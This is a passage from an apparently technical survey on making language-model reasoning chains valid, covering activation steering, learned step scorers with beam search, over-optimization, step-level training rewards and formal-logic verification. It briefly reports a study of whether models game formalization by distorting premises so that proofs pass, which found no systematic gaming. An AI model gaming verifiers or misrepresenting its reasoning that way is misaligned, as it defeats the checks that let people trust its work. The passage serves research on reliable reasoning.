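Adding doubt did not improve accuracy. Steering lightly in the direction −N nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs, from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer, while accuracy fell by 0.6 points, well within the range of chance. At full strength, 55% of the answers hit the token limit and accuracy fell by 5 points. The early work on backtracking vectors lacked this accuracy measurement, and the results do not support the idea that more backtracking means better reasoning.

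### Steering toward progress

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPS, a method that contrasts good and bad next steps from the same point in a chain rather than changing how often a habit occurs. Both groups of steps follow the same problem and earlier reasoning, so the resulting direction should contain less information about the subject matter than SEAL's.

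The researchers start with reasoning chains for 200 mathematics problems and select the 20% of step boundaries where the model is most uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, the model writes 32 alternative next steps. GPT-5.6 then judges whether each step is valid and whether it advances the solution. A step counts as good if it is sound, apart from minor slips, and makes substantial progress, and as bad if it is invalid, harmful, repetitive or otherwise unproductive. The researchers discard the steps in between.

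For each good step, they average its hidden states and subtract the average for the bad steps from the same point. They group the points into 8 to 10 regions with similar hidden states and keep 4 to 8 typical directions for each region. When the model reaches an uncertain boundary in a new problem, the program finds the nearest region, picks one of its directions at random, and adds it throughout the next step:

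h ← h + αd

The strength α ranges from 0.5 to 1 and rises with the model's uncertainty. The pick is random so that the chains vary when the model makes several attempts at a problem, which helps if a later program can select the best one.

Averages over six mathematics tests appear below. The columns for four attempts count a problem as solved if any of the four is right.

| Model | One attempt, unsteered | One attempt, SPS | Four attempts, unsteered | Four attempts, SPS |
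|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 84.4% |

The limit was 32,768 tokens, so short answers are less likely to explain the gain than they were for SEAL. Variety seems to explain only part of it, because a competing method that just makes the chains more varied raised the smallest model's four-attempt score to 65.0%, a little under half as large an improvement as SPS produced. Three of the six tests are small, though, and that model's rise from 63.3% to 76.7% on AIME 2024 amounts to four problems.

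The SPS results are hard to explain because the direction d has length one and α is at most one, so the state moves by at most one unit at a time. According to *VERS*, hidden states in Qwen3-1.7B have an average length of about 900 at layer 20, the layer SPS steers. The weakest steering in *VERS* was more than 200 times stronger than this one-unit maximum. When Zhuang and colleagues added or subtracted one unit of SEAL's direction in a similar model, accuracy changed by no more than a point. Either the published formula for SPS omits a scaling factor or something other than the size of the shift explains the gains. An independent replication would be particularly useful.

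Even if the gains hold up, they don't show that the steps became more valid, because the labels combine validity with progress and the tests check only final answers. Having GPT-5.6 judge validity and progress separately for steered and unsteered steps would show which improved.

### Asking for a type of inference

A user might also want to control the type of inference in a chain. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction infers a rule from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. In *Compliance versus Sensibility* (2026), Tan, Valentino and colleagues told eight models which type to use, whether or not it suited the question. The questions included FOLIO problems for deduction, number sequences for induction, and short stories with a missing middle for abduction. A language model then judged which type each chain had used.

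In 43.5% of cases, the models ignored the instruction and used the type of reasoning that suited the question. In 18.6%, they followed an unsuitable instruction. About two-thirds of the instructions were unsuitable, so the models followed a little over a quarter of the unsuitable ones.

Some chains only appeared to use the requested strategy. When told to use abduction, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then deduced that Missoula is in Montana from a premise that contained this fact. Counting words associated with abduction would have classified this chain as abduction.

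Tan and colleagues made a steering vector for OLMo 3 7B, the least compliant model, by subtracting its average hidden state in chains where it disobeyed an instruction from the average in chains where it complied. They paired chains that had the same instruction and were either both right or both wrong, so the vector should not simply encode correctness. This control is better than those in most of the experiments on validity. Adding the vector in the middle layers raised compliance by up to 29%.

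Steering had mixed effects on accuracy. On the story questions, as steering became stronger, accuracy fell steadily under instructions to use abduction, the suitable type of inference, partly because the model stopped putting its answer inside the required tags. Under the two unsuitable instructions, accuracy first fell and then rose. Subtracting the vector raised accuracy under all three instructions, but the model then more often answered without reasoning. Those answers were more accurate, but they contained no reasoning chain in which to control the type of inference.

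## Selecting among candidate steps with a learned scorer

Instead of changing hidden states, a program can use a step scorer to choose among several versions of the next step.

If each of 20 independent steps is valid with probability 0.95, the whole chain is valid about 36% of the time. Raising the probability for each step to 0.98 increases this to about 67%, and a fairly ordinary scorer would be enough to do that. Suppose the model writes two candidates for every step. Both are invalid 0.25% of the time, and exactly one is invalid 9.5% of the time. A scorer that picks the valid candidate in 82% of these mixed pairs raises the share of valid steps to 98%.

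Assuming independence makes this look easier than it is. Suppose instead that the model always gets 19 of the steps right and gets the remaining one right 36% of the time. Without a scorer, the chain still succeeds 36% of the time. But two candidates for the hard step will often both be wrong, so the same scorer raises the success rate only to about 50%.

The calculation also ignores repairs. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build them into their scorer. It estimates the probability α that a step breaks a sound chain and the probability β that a step repairs a broken one. The chance p that the chain is sound after step t is then

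p(t) = (1 − α)·p(t − 1) + β·[1 − p(t − 1)]

With α = 0.05 and β = 0, this gives the 36% above. With β = 0.2 instead, 80% of chains are sound after 20 steps, and lowering α to 0.02 raises that only to 91%. A scorer therefore helps less when the model repairs its own mistakes.

### Where the labels come from

A step scorer is usually a language model with an added output that gives each partial chain a number, often between 0 and 1. It learns from chains with labelled steps.

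Lightman and colleagues built the PRM800K dataset by paying people to mark the steps of maths solutions as good, neutral or bad. Such labels come closest to judging validity, but they are expensive. The annotators stopped at the first error, so the dataset contains little about the steps after a mistake. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, add that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels just over 75% of the time, which means many labels could be wrong.

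Math-Shepherd, from 2024, removed the need for people. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model write several continuations, and computes

score of the step = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (all continuations)

If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This method requires only the final answer to each problem, but scoring a 20-step solution takes 160 continuations at eight per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method that uses binary search to find only the first error. It tests a step in the middle, then moves to the later half if any continuation succeeds and to the earlier half otherwise. For 20 steps, this takes about five tests.

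The third source is an automatic judge, a strong language model that reads the solution and marks each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that scorers trained on labels from judges or people outperformed those trained on continuations. It then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations placed the error at the same step. About 40% of 860,000 examples survived, and a scorer trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. (Formal tools can supply labels too.)

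### Chance of success and validity

The fraction of successful continuations estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given point, but it doesn't always show whether the last step was valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 is invalid, but the step gets the highest score because every continuation from 1/4 will be right. Proving that Fae the cat is a mammal is valid but doesn't help to show that she is not herbivorous, so continuations from that step may fail more often.

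The score also depends on which model writes the continuations. A weak model may fail after a valid step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it, while a reasoning model may correct an invalid step and still succeed.

Pisano and Navigli's results suggest how much the source of a scorer's labels can matter. They trained two scorers from the same 7-billion-parameter maths model, one on PRM800K, which has human labels, and the other on Math-Shepherd, which derives its labels from continuations. On flawed solutions to olympiad problems, the PRM800K scorer located the first error 48.4% of the time and the Math-Shepherd scorer 7.3%. The Math-Shepherd scorer recognised 95.9% of the flawless solutions, compared with 56.0% for the other, but only because it approved nearly everything. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

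### Step-level beam search

The simplest way to use a scorer is to pick the best of several finished solutions, which is called best-of-N. Lightman and colleagues got their 2023 result on MATH-500 this way. Step-level beam search uses the scorer earlier, while the chains are still incomplete:

1. The model writes several first steps.
2. The scorer rates each partial chain.
3. The program keeps the B best chains and discards the rest.
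4. The model writes w different next steps for each chain that remains, and the program returns to step 2.
5. When the chains are complete, the program chooses an answer.

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15, and the model must find how many minutes the journey takes. With B = 2 and w = 2, a search might go like this:

| Round | Latest step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: From 9:40 to 10:00 is 20 minutes. | 0.90 | yes |
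| 1 | B: From 9:40 to 12:40 is 180 minutes. | 0.80 | yes |
| 1 | C: 12.15 − 9.40 = 2.75, so it takes 2.75 hours. | 0.40 | no |
| 1 | D: Convert both times to seconds. | 0.30 | no |
| 2 | After A: From 10:00 to 12:15 is 135 minutes. | 0.85 | yes |
| 2 | After A: From 10:00 to 12:15 is 215 minutes. | 0.60 | no |
| 2 | After B: That is 25 minutes too long, so it takes 155. | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | After B: That is 15 minutes too long, so it takes 165. | 0.50 | no |

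In the third round, the chain from A adds 20 and 135, so both chains end in 155, the right answer. The search also discarded D, a clumsy but valid start. If the scorer had mistakenly given the 215-minute step a score of 0.96, that step would have displaced the correct 135-minute step.

The program can take the final answer from the highest-scoring chain or use a weighted vote, in which each answer receives the sum of the scores of the chains that end in it. RPC also uses a weighted vote, but its weights are the model's own probabilities.

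### Gains over self-consistency

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, note that studies of guided search routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding. Greedy decoding generates only one chain, so much of that gain could come from the search's extra computation. Self-consistency with the same number of chains is a fairer baseline.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the best results against that baseline in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on 2.5 million chains, each labelled only by how it ended. Reasoning models write long chains with no clear division into steps, so the search selects among blocks of 4,096 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of DeepSeek's small reasoning models on four sets of 30 competition problems.

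| Model and budget | Self-consistency | Search with the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 256 chains | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7B, 128 chains | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14B, 64 chains | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Running the scorer adds less than 1% to the computation, so the comparison is fair. But over half of the smallest model's gain comes from the final vote. Weighting the votes of unguided chains by their scores raised accuracy to 43.2%, and guiding the chains added another 2.5 points. The gain from guiding depends on the scorer, because a search that picked blocks at random did worse.

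The scorer, which was trained on continuations by the smallest model, helped the largest model least. On AIME 2025, one of the four tests, the search lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%.

As with several steering methods, part of the gain may come from finishing more answers. Up to half of the smallest model's ordinary chains hit the token cap. The scorer's training labels had a separate class for unfinished chains, so it could learn to avoid blocks likely to lead to them. The search shortened the average response from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Wang and colleagues do not separate the effect of finishing more answers from that of better reasoning. Smaller blocks made the search less accurate, so these results don't support selecting individual steps.

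Scorers built for individual steps have done worse. With two older 7-billion-parameter scorers, the same search reached only 40.2% and 41.6%, barely better than self-consistency. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) paired one of these scorers with the ordinary maths model from the same developer, where it should work best. Across 23 collections of problems, self-consistency with eight chains averaged 71.4%, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and best-of-8 72.7%. The beam searches generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight chains was right in 79.8% of cases, so the scorer often failed to pick an available correct solution.

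*PRISM* (2026) has no trained scorer. It prompts the same model that writes the solutions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to check each step. The model first writes ten solutions and then rewrites them over five rounds, and a rewrite with score s′ replaces a solution with score s with probability

min[1, (s′/s)^1.25]

A rewrite that scores higher therefore always replaces the old solution, and one that scores lower sometimes does. "Rewriting alone" in the table refers to SciMaster, which critiques and rewrites every solution without using a score.

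| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA (science) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, ten chains | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | 1 |
| Score-weighted vote, same ten chains | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 1.2 |
| Rewriting alone | 84.4% | 70.0% | 63.4% | 7.6 |
| *PRISM* | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 7.8 |

The scores made almost no difference to the vote on the original ten solutions. The large gain over self-consistency takes nearly eight times as much compute, and *PRISM* does not test self-consistency with eight times as many chains. The scores add 5 to 8 points over rewriting alone, which uses about the same compute. On the two maths competitions, this gain is fewer than two problems out of 30. Another method, which combines solutions without scoring them, reached 87.8%, 77.8% and 68.6% with about 60% of *PRISM*'s compute.

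Self-consistency is also a weak baseline for very small models, so a scorer that beats it on them may not be very good. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and sampled five chains per question. Voting only on the questions where it helped would have given 109–174% of the accuracy of always voting, so voting must often have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

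### Over-optimization

A search that picks the highest-scoring step also favors steps the scorer overrates. Suppose a scorer gives excellent marks to 5% of invalid steps. With 20 invalid candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets excellent marks, and the search will probably choose it. This is called over-optimization, and it happens more often the harder a search selects on an imperfect score.

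Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, work out a minimum for this risk. They call a partial chain viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and treat its score as its true value plus a systematic error and random noise. Imagine a cutoff. If all V viable candidates score below it and at least one of the U non-viable candidates scores above it, the search picks a non-viable one. The chance of a wrong pick is therefore at least

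Φ(a)^V · [1 − Φ(a + g)^U]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and a sets the cutoff. Before noise, the largest advantage of a viable candidate over a non-viable one is g standard deviations of the noise. With one viable candidate and g = 2, the best choice of a gives a minimum risk of 2.5% for one non-viable candidate, 20% for 15, and 38% for 60.

Writing more candidates also makes a viable one more likely, so a wider search can still help. The danger is greatest when the model seldom writes a viable step. The risk accumulates over the chain. If a search has at least a 5% chance of losing its last viable chain at every step, it still has one after 20 steps at most 36% of the time. Keeping several chains reduces the risk, because several non-viable candidates must then outscore every viable one.

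The analysis assumes that losing the last viable chain is final. This assumption suits the ordinary models that Joo and Klabjan tested, but a reasoning model can return to the question and start again, so almost any of its partial chains is viable.

Other experiments fit this account. When Cinquin and colleagues kept only the best next step and raised the number of candidates from 6 to 20, accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. They also found that scores are less reliable early in a chain. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Gan and colleagues ran beam search on MATH-500 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a scorer trained only on human labels. Accuracy was 62.3% with four candidates per chain and 61.4% with twelve. A single chain from the same model averages 65.8%, although the settings may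 not match exactly. With their own scorer, which also learns from final answers, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.8% as the number of candidates grew.

Most of that improvement seems to come from the final answers. Gan and colleagues' scorer guided searches much better when trained on final answers alone than on step labels alone (69.5% against 59.7%), but it was slightly worse at finding the first error. The scorer trained on final answers had more examples, which may explain some of its advantage. Still, a scorer can improve the answers a search finds without being better at recognising invalid steps.

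### Keeping candidates that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy changes how the search uses the scores. If two partial chains are similar, the scorer probably makes the same mistake about both, so keeping both is risky. Their method, maximin search, chooses the set of chains with the largest value of

(sum of the scores) − B̃·√(sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs in the set)

Each chain counts as a pair with itself, with similarity 1. The method estimates B̃, which reflects how unreliable the scores seem, from how much they vary within a chain. Suppose B̃ is 0.3 and the search must keep two of three chains. X scores 0.90, Y scores 0.88 and resembles X with similarity 0.9, and Z scores 0.80 and resembles neither. X and Y together come to 1.78 − 0.3·√3.8, or about 1.20. X and Z come to 1.70 − 0.3·√2, or about 1.28, so the method keeps X and Z. If similar chains have similar errors,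 this maximises the total true value in the worst case.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for two small models with the same scorer.

| Model and budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search with the scorer | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 chains | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 chains | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 chains | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
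| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 chains | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search beat ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points, with almost no extra computation. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35%, but this figure depends heavily on tests with very low scores. On AIME 2024, for example, a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% is an 88% improvement, though it amounts to two or three problems out of 30. The gains over best-of-N are smaller, and the paper does not compare the method with self-consistency.

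In another test, they added random noise to the scores on 100 problems. At one moderately high noise level, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This supports the claim that the method tolerates an unreliable scorer, although each percentage point is a single answer.

### Step-level rewards in training

Developers can also use step scores to train the model, so that it doesn't need a search afterwards. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a group of solutions, a program scores each one 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the better solutions more likely. If every solution in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Step scores could help in these cases by rewarding solutions that begin well.

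Gan and colleagues used step scores in these cases and rewarded only the final answer otherwise. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Final answers only | 63.0% |
| With a scorer trained on human labels | 59.0% |
| With the 7B scorer that Cinquin and colleagues tested | 63.3% |
| With Gan and colleagues' scorer | 65.4% |

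A poor scorer therefore eliminated the whole benefit of training. In the best result, accuracy on AIME rose from 23.3% to 38.9%, but the average over the other five tests was 70.7%, compared with 70.9% for training on final answers only. Credit for partial work may matter mainly on problems that the model almost never solves, but AIME has few problems, so that conclusion needs more evidence.

Rewarding intermediate results that a program can check seems to work better. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) breaks each difficult problem into a sequence of smaller questions with known answers, which are not shown to the model. Half of the reward is for the smaller questions and half is for the final answer. An answer counts only if all the earlier ones are right, so the model cannot earn credit by guessing later answers after a mistake. If it gets the first two of four smaller questions right and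 the third wrong, its reward is 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, whatever it writes afterwards.

In a second stage, a language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. Solutions with more useful steps receive a higher reward, but only if the final answer is right, so wrong answers that read well earn nothing. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a method for training models to write code likewise rewards good reasoning only when the program works.

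With an 8-billion-parameter model and one set of training problems, rewarding final answers gave 55.8% average accuracy on four tests. Adding the smaller questions raised this to 65.9%. Adding the judged steps as well raised it only to 66.4%, but cut the average response from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. On a second set of training problems, the three accuracies were 53.6%, 62.4% and 64.8%. So most of the gain came from answers that a program checked. The denser reward may not explain all of that gain, because breaking a problem into smaller questions also shows the model how to approach it.

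### Outside mathematics

Most step scorers are trained on maths problems, and they are much worse at finding errors in other subjects. Pisano and Navigli tested this using the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating the first error in flawed solutions and one for recognising flawless solutions. A scorer that marks every step correct therefore gets zero. All four scorers below started from the same 7-billion-parameter maths model.

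| Training labels | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 25.8 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 47.5 | 40.0 | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Judge and continuations in agreement | 55.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Human labels plus planning problems | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 27.6 |

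The planning problems in the last row are tasks such as stacking blocks, with steps that a planning program had labelled. They helped in every subject, including maths, so some of what a scorer learns about checking steps transfers. Even so, logic remained one of the weakest subjects for all four scorers. A scorer trained on maths is therefore likely to miss many invalid steps when used to steer a chain of deductions.

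Scorers that don't depend on maths labels have done better outside maths. *PRISM* uses the model itself as the judge and improved results on science questions. On two sets of programming problems, it scored 80.3% and 72.8%, compared with 74.2% and 71.1% for the method that combines solutions without scoring them, which uses less compute. *PRISM* does not compare its programming results with self-consistency.

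*KARL* (2026) trained a scorer on its own model's attempts at questions that require searching through many documents. The answers are short facts, so voting is possible. A vote weighted by the scores beat a plain vote, while picking the highest-scoring attempt did worse than voting. Wang and colleagues found the same ranking of the three methods in mathematics. The weighted vote is less prone to over-optimization because one mistaken high score cannot easily outweigh several chains that agree on another answer.

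## Checking and constraining steps with formal logic

The step scorers that did best on mathematics still missed many errors in logic problems. Formal tools avoid this weakness because a solver or proof checker accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the premises by fixed rules, however a step is worded and however plausible it seems. But these tools can't process English, so a person or a language model has to translate each step into a formal language.

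### A valid step and an invalid step

The usual procedure isolates a step, lists the premises it relies on, translates them and the conclusion into formal statements, and submits these to the tool. Take the valid step about Tweety:

∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x)), bird(tweety) ⊢ can_fly(tweety)

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from those on the left. To test this, a solver assumes the premises and the negation of the conclusion, then searches for a situation in which all of them hold. Here, Tweety would have to be a bird that cannot fly, which the rule excludes, so the step is valid. Lean instead checks a proof that a model or a search program has to supply. In this case, the proof applies the rule to Tweety.

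The invalid step about Tweety becomes:

∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x)), can_fly(tweety) ⊢ bird(tweety)

This fallacy, inferring A from "if A, then B" and B, is called affirming the consequent. The solver assumes that Tweety is not a bird and finds no conflict, because Tweety might be a bat. It returns this case as a counterexample.

The program can then accept the first step and reject the second. After a rejection, it can show the model the counterexample and ask it to fix the step, or delete the step and sample another. In richer mathematics, the tool may find neither a proof nor a counterexample before time runs out, so the program also needs a rule for those cases.

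The checker also has to track which steps depend on which. If it has rejected "Tweety is a bird", it should not approve the later step that Tweety lays eggs, even though that step is valid on its own.

A certificate from such a tool shows only that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. The premises may still be false, or they may not match the question because it was translated incorrectly.

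### Allowing only certified inferences

LogicGuide, a 2023 system, applies formal logic before the model has written a step. The model first writes the premises in formal notation. When it is ready to draw a conclusion, LogicGuide works out what follows from the facts so far and blocks any token that would not form part of one of those conclusions. LogicGuide then adds the model's chosen conclusion to the facts. If the premises are that birds can fly and that Tweety can fly, the model cannot write "Tweety is a bird" as an inference.

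LogicGuide raised the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA by up to 35% on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and a test of syllogisms. It also sharply reduced content effects, because a model may still favor a believable conclusion but can choose it only if it follows from the premises.

The constraint does not help the model choose among valid inferences, so LogicGuide would certify the valid but misleading steps behind most of the older models' failures on PrOntoQA. It also can't detect when the model has written down a premise incorrectly.

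LogicGuide can also supply training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA improved when they trained on their own reasoning, provided the training set contained only certified chains. They then did better on the reading test ReClor without using formal notation, so some of the benefit carried over to ordinary prose, although ReClor scores only the final answer.

### Checking a finished chain

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks the chain after the model has finished it. A language model translates the chain into a small programming language that labels each step as a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or the conclusion, and lists the earlier statements the step uses. A program then checks that no step relies on a later one, redoes the calculations, and tests constraints such as "the robot never enters a blocked square". If anything fails, the model receives a message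 identifying the faulty step, then writes a new version, up to five times.

VeryTrace uses a language model to judge whether a conclusion follows from the premises and the rule. It resembles a proof checker but does not prove deductions, so the model checking the invalid step about Tweety might also accept it.

The share of checks done by a program varies with the subject. On AIME 2025, a program handled 80.7% of the checks on calculations and 10.8% of those on constraints. On CLUTRR, where the model reads a story and works out how two people are related, the figures were 2.8% and 0.8%.

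The table gives results for an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model, Qwen3-Next-Thinking. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions to test its own draft. Natural Program has the model write explicit deductive steps and checks them against their premises.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
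| Natural Program | 83.3% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The gain in planning is large, but on AIME VeryTrace solved one more problem out of 30 than Chain-of-Verification, and on family relations the two methods tied. Zhong and colleagues did not test self-consistency, although VeryTrace may write six chains for one question and uses more model calls to translate and check them.

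In a separate experiment, a language model's judgement replaced every mechanical check. Average success in planning fell only from 90.3% to 86.7%, so most of the improvement there seems to come from spelling out the steps and having a model review them. On AIME, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as for an ordinary chain, but the drop was only two problems.

The results for weaker models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B's score on AIME rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, but Qwen3-Next-Thinking did the translating and reviewing. Since Qwen can solve most of these problems itself, its feedback may have included parts of the solutions.

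On grade-school solutions already known to be flawed or correct, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. If a model solved 90 of 100 problems correctly, VeryTrace would at those rates send back about nine of the ten flawed solutions and about ten of the 90 correct ones for repair, so more than half of the solutions it sent back would be correct.

### Training a model to write small formal inferences

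*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses formal checks as a training reward. In its method, PRoSFI, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model writes a short record after each piece of reasoning. For the valid step about Tweety, the record would list the two premises, the rule and the conclusion can_fly(tweety). An automatic prover must then derive that conclusion from those premises, so the model never writes a proof. Each step may cite at most four earlier statements, which keeps the prover's task small.

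The reward depends on the whole chain:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
- 0 otherwise

Training makes chains with above-average rewards more likely. If four chains for the same problem earn 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.425, so training discourages the two that earned 0.3, which reached the right answer through an unverified step. Training would encourage them if only the answer counted.

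The researchers used two sets of generated logic problems, ProverQA and a harder set made by the same procedure. The table shows how often each model got the right answer. It also shows how often the answer was right and the language model gpt-oss-120b, acting as a judge, considered every step valid.

| Training reward | Right answer, hard | Right and sound, hard | Right answer, harder set | Right and sound, harder set |
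|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs of each step | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard problems right, and its reasoning was sound on 9.0%. Rewarding final answers therefore doubled accuracy but left most of the reasoning unsound. PRoSFI raised soundness by 54 points with almost no change in accuracy, so an experiment that measured only answers would have missed nearly all of that gain.

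Some of the 54-point improvement could come from more explicit writing, because the judge may be stricter with chains that skip steps than with chains that list every premise. But soundness also rose on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. It went from 47.9% to 80.9% on puzzles with eight people, one more than in training.

When asked for Lean code, the small model gave both a correct answer and Lean proofs that passed in only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard problems. Many of those proofs were a single general-purpose command with little connection to the written reasoning.

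The task was easier than ordinary reasoning because the premises were already in formal notation, so the model did not have to translate them. Chen and colleagues also made it easier by leaving out every problem whose correct answer was "uncertain". The omitted problems would expose mistakes such as affirming the consequent, since the correct answer to "Is Tweety a bird?" is that the premises don't settle it.

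### Translations that remove the error

Translation is the main weakness of these methods. Suppose a translator reads the invalid step about Tweety and supplies a premise that seems to be missing:

∀x (can_fly(x) → bird(x)), can_fly(tweety) ⊢ bird(tweety)

This inference is valid, so the checker accepts it. But the translation changed the chain's claim that every bird can fly into the claim that everything that can fly is a bird.

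In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call such a change a silent correction. The opposite failure, error induction, turns a valid step into a false formal statement. To measure both, they collected 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had found free of errors. GPT-5.2 then made a subtly false version of each step. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a small theorem-proving model tried to prove each translation and its negation.

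If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator has almost certainly changed its meaning. The method needs no reference translation, only confidence that the altered steps really are false, and three language models judged that 97.8% of them were. The overall score combines three failures:

U = ½·(valid steps that became false) + ½·(false steps that became true) + (failed translations)

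The first two terms are shares of the original and altered steps, and the third is a share of all translations. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 5 valid steps become false, 30 false steps become true, and 10 of the 200 translations fail. Then U is 0.025 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.225. This is a minimum, because the prover misses some cases and a provable translation of a valid step can still differ in meaning from the step.

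In one of their examples, the original step correctly derives 3^(x+2) = 45 from 3^x = 5, and the altered step derives 51 instead. Kimina, a translator built for Lean, treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Because the premise is impossible, any conclusion follows from it, including 51.

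Other translators removed errors in simpler ways. StepFun was given the claim that 2 × 54 is 118 and wrote a theorem with the correct product. GPT-5.2 was given a wrong length of 12 for a line segment, left out the geometry, and wrote that 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 added a false equation to the premises and then derived the same equation as the conclusion.

All four translators trained specifically for Lean often corrected false steps. Goedel had the fewest failed translations and rarely made valid steps false, but it corrected false steps the most on the three harder sets of problems. When a simple program rather than GPT-5.2 altered the steps, the share of false steps that became provable in Goedel's translations rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on those sets.

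Cornish and colleagues conclude that the translators that best preserve valid steps are also the most prone to silent correction. Part of that pattern follows from how they count, because a failed translation can't also be a silent correction, so a translator that often fails has fewer chances to make one. Comparing silent correction rates among successful translations only would be fairer.

The general-purpose models corrected fewer errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better overall scores than Goedel on every set. The general-purpose models are much larger than the specialised translators, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their prompt also told them not to correct mistakes and included examples of false statements translated faithfully. Such a prompt is easy to add, so anyone who checks chains this way should probably use one.

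Models do not seem to mistranslate problems deliberately to make conclusions provable. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on translating and proving 303 logic problems. The proofs compiled 87–99% of the time, and the researchers found no systematic attempt to distort the premises. They caution, however, that a valid proof does not guarantee a faithful translation.

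### Unstated premises

A translator must sometimes add premises, because ordinary reasoning leaves much unstated. "Anna is Ben's mother, so she is older than Ben" needs the premise that mothers are older than their children. Without it, a strict translation would make this sensible step invalid. *Know Your Limits* reports the same tension in questions about legal contracts, where language models often relied on assumptions not in the text, while solvers gave stricter and more conservative answers.

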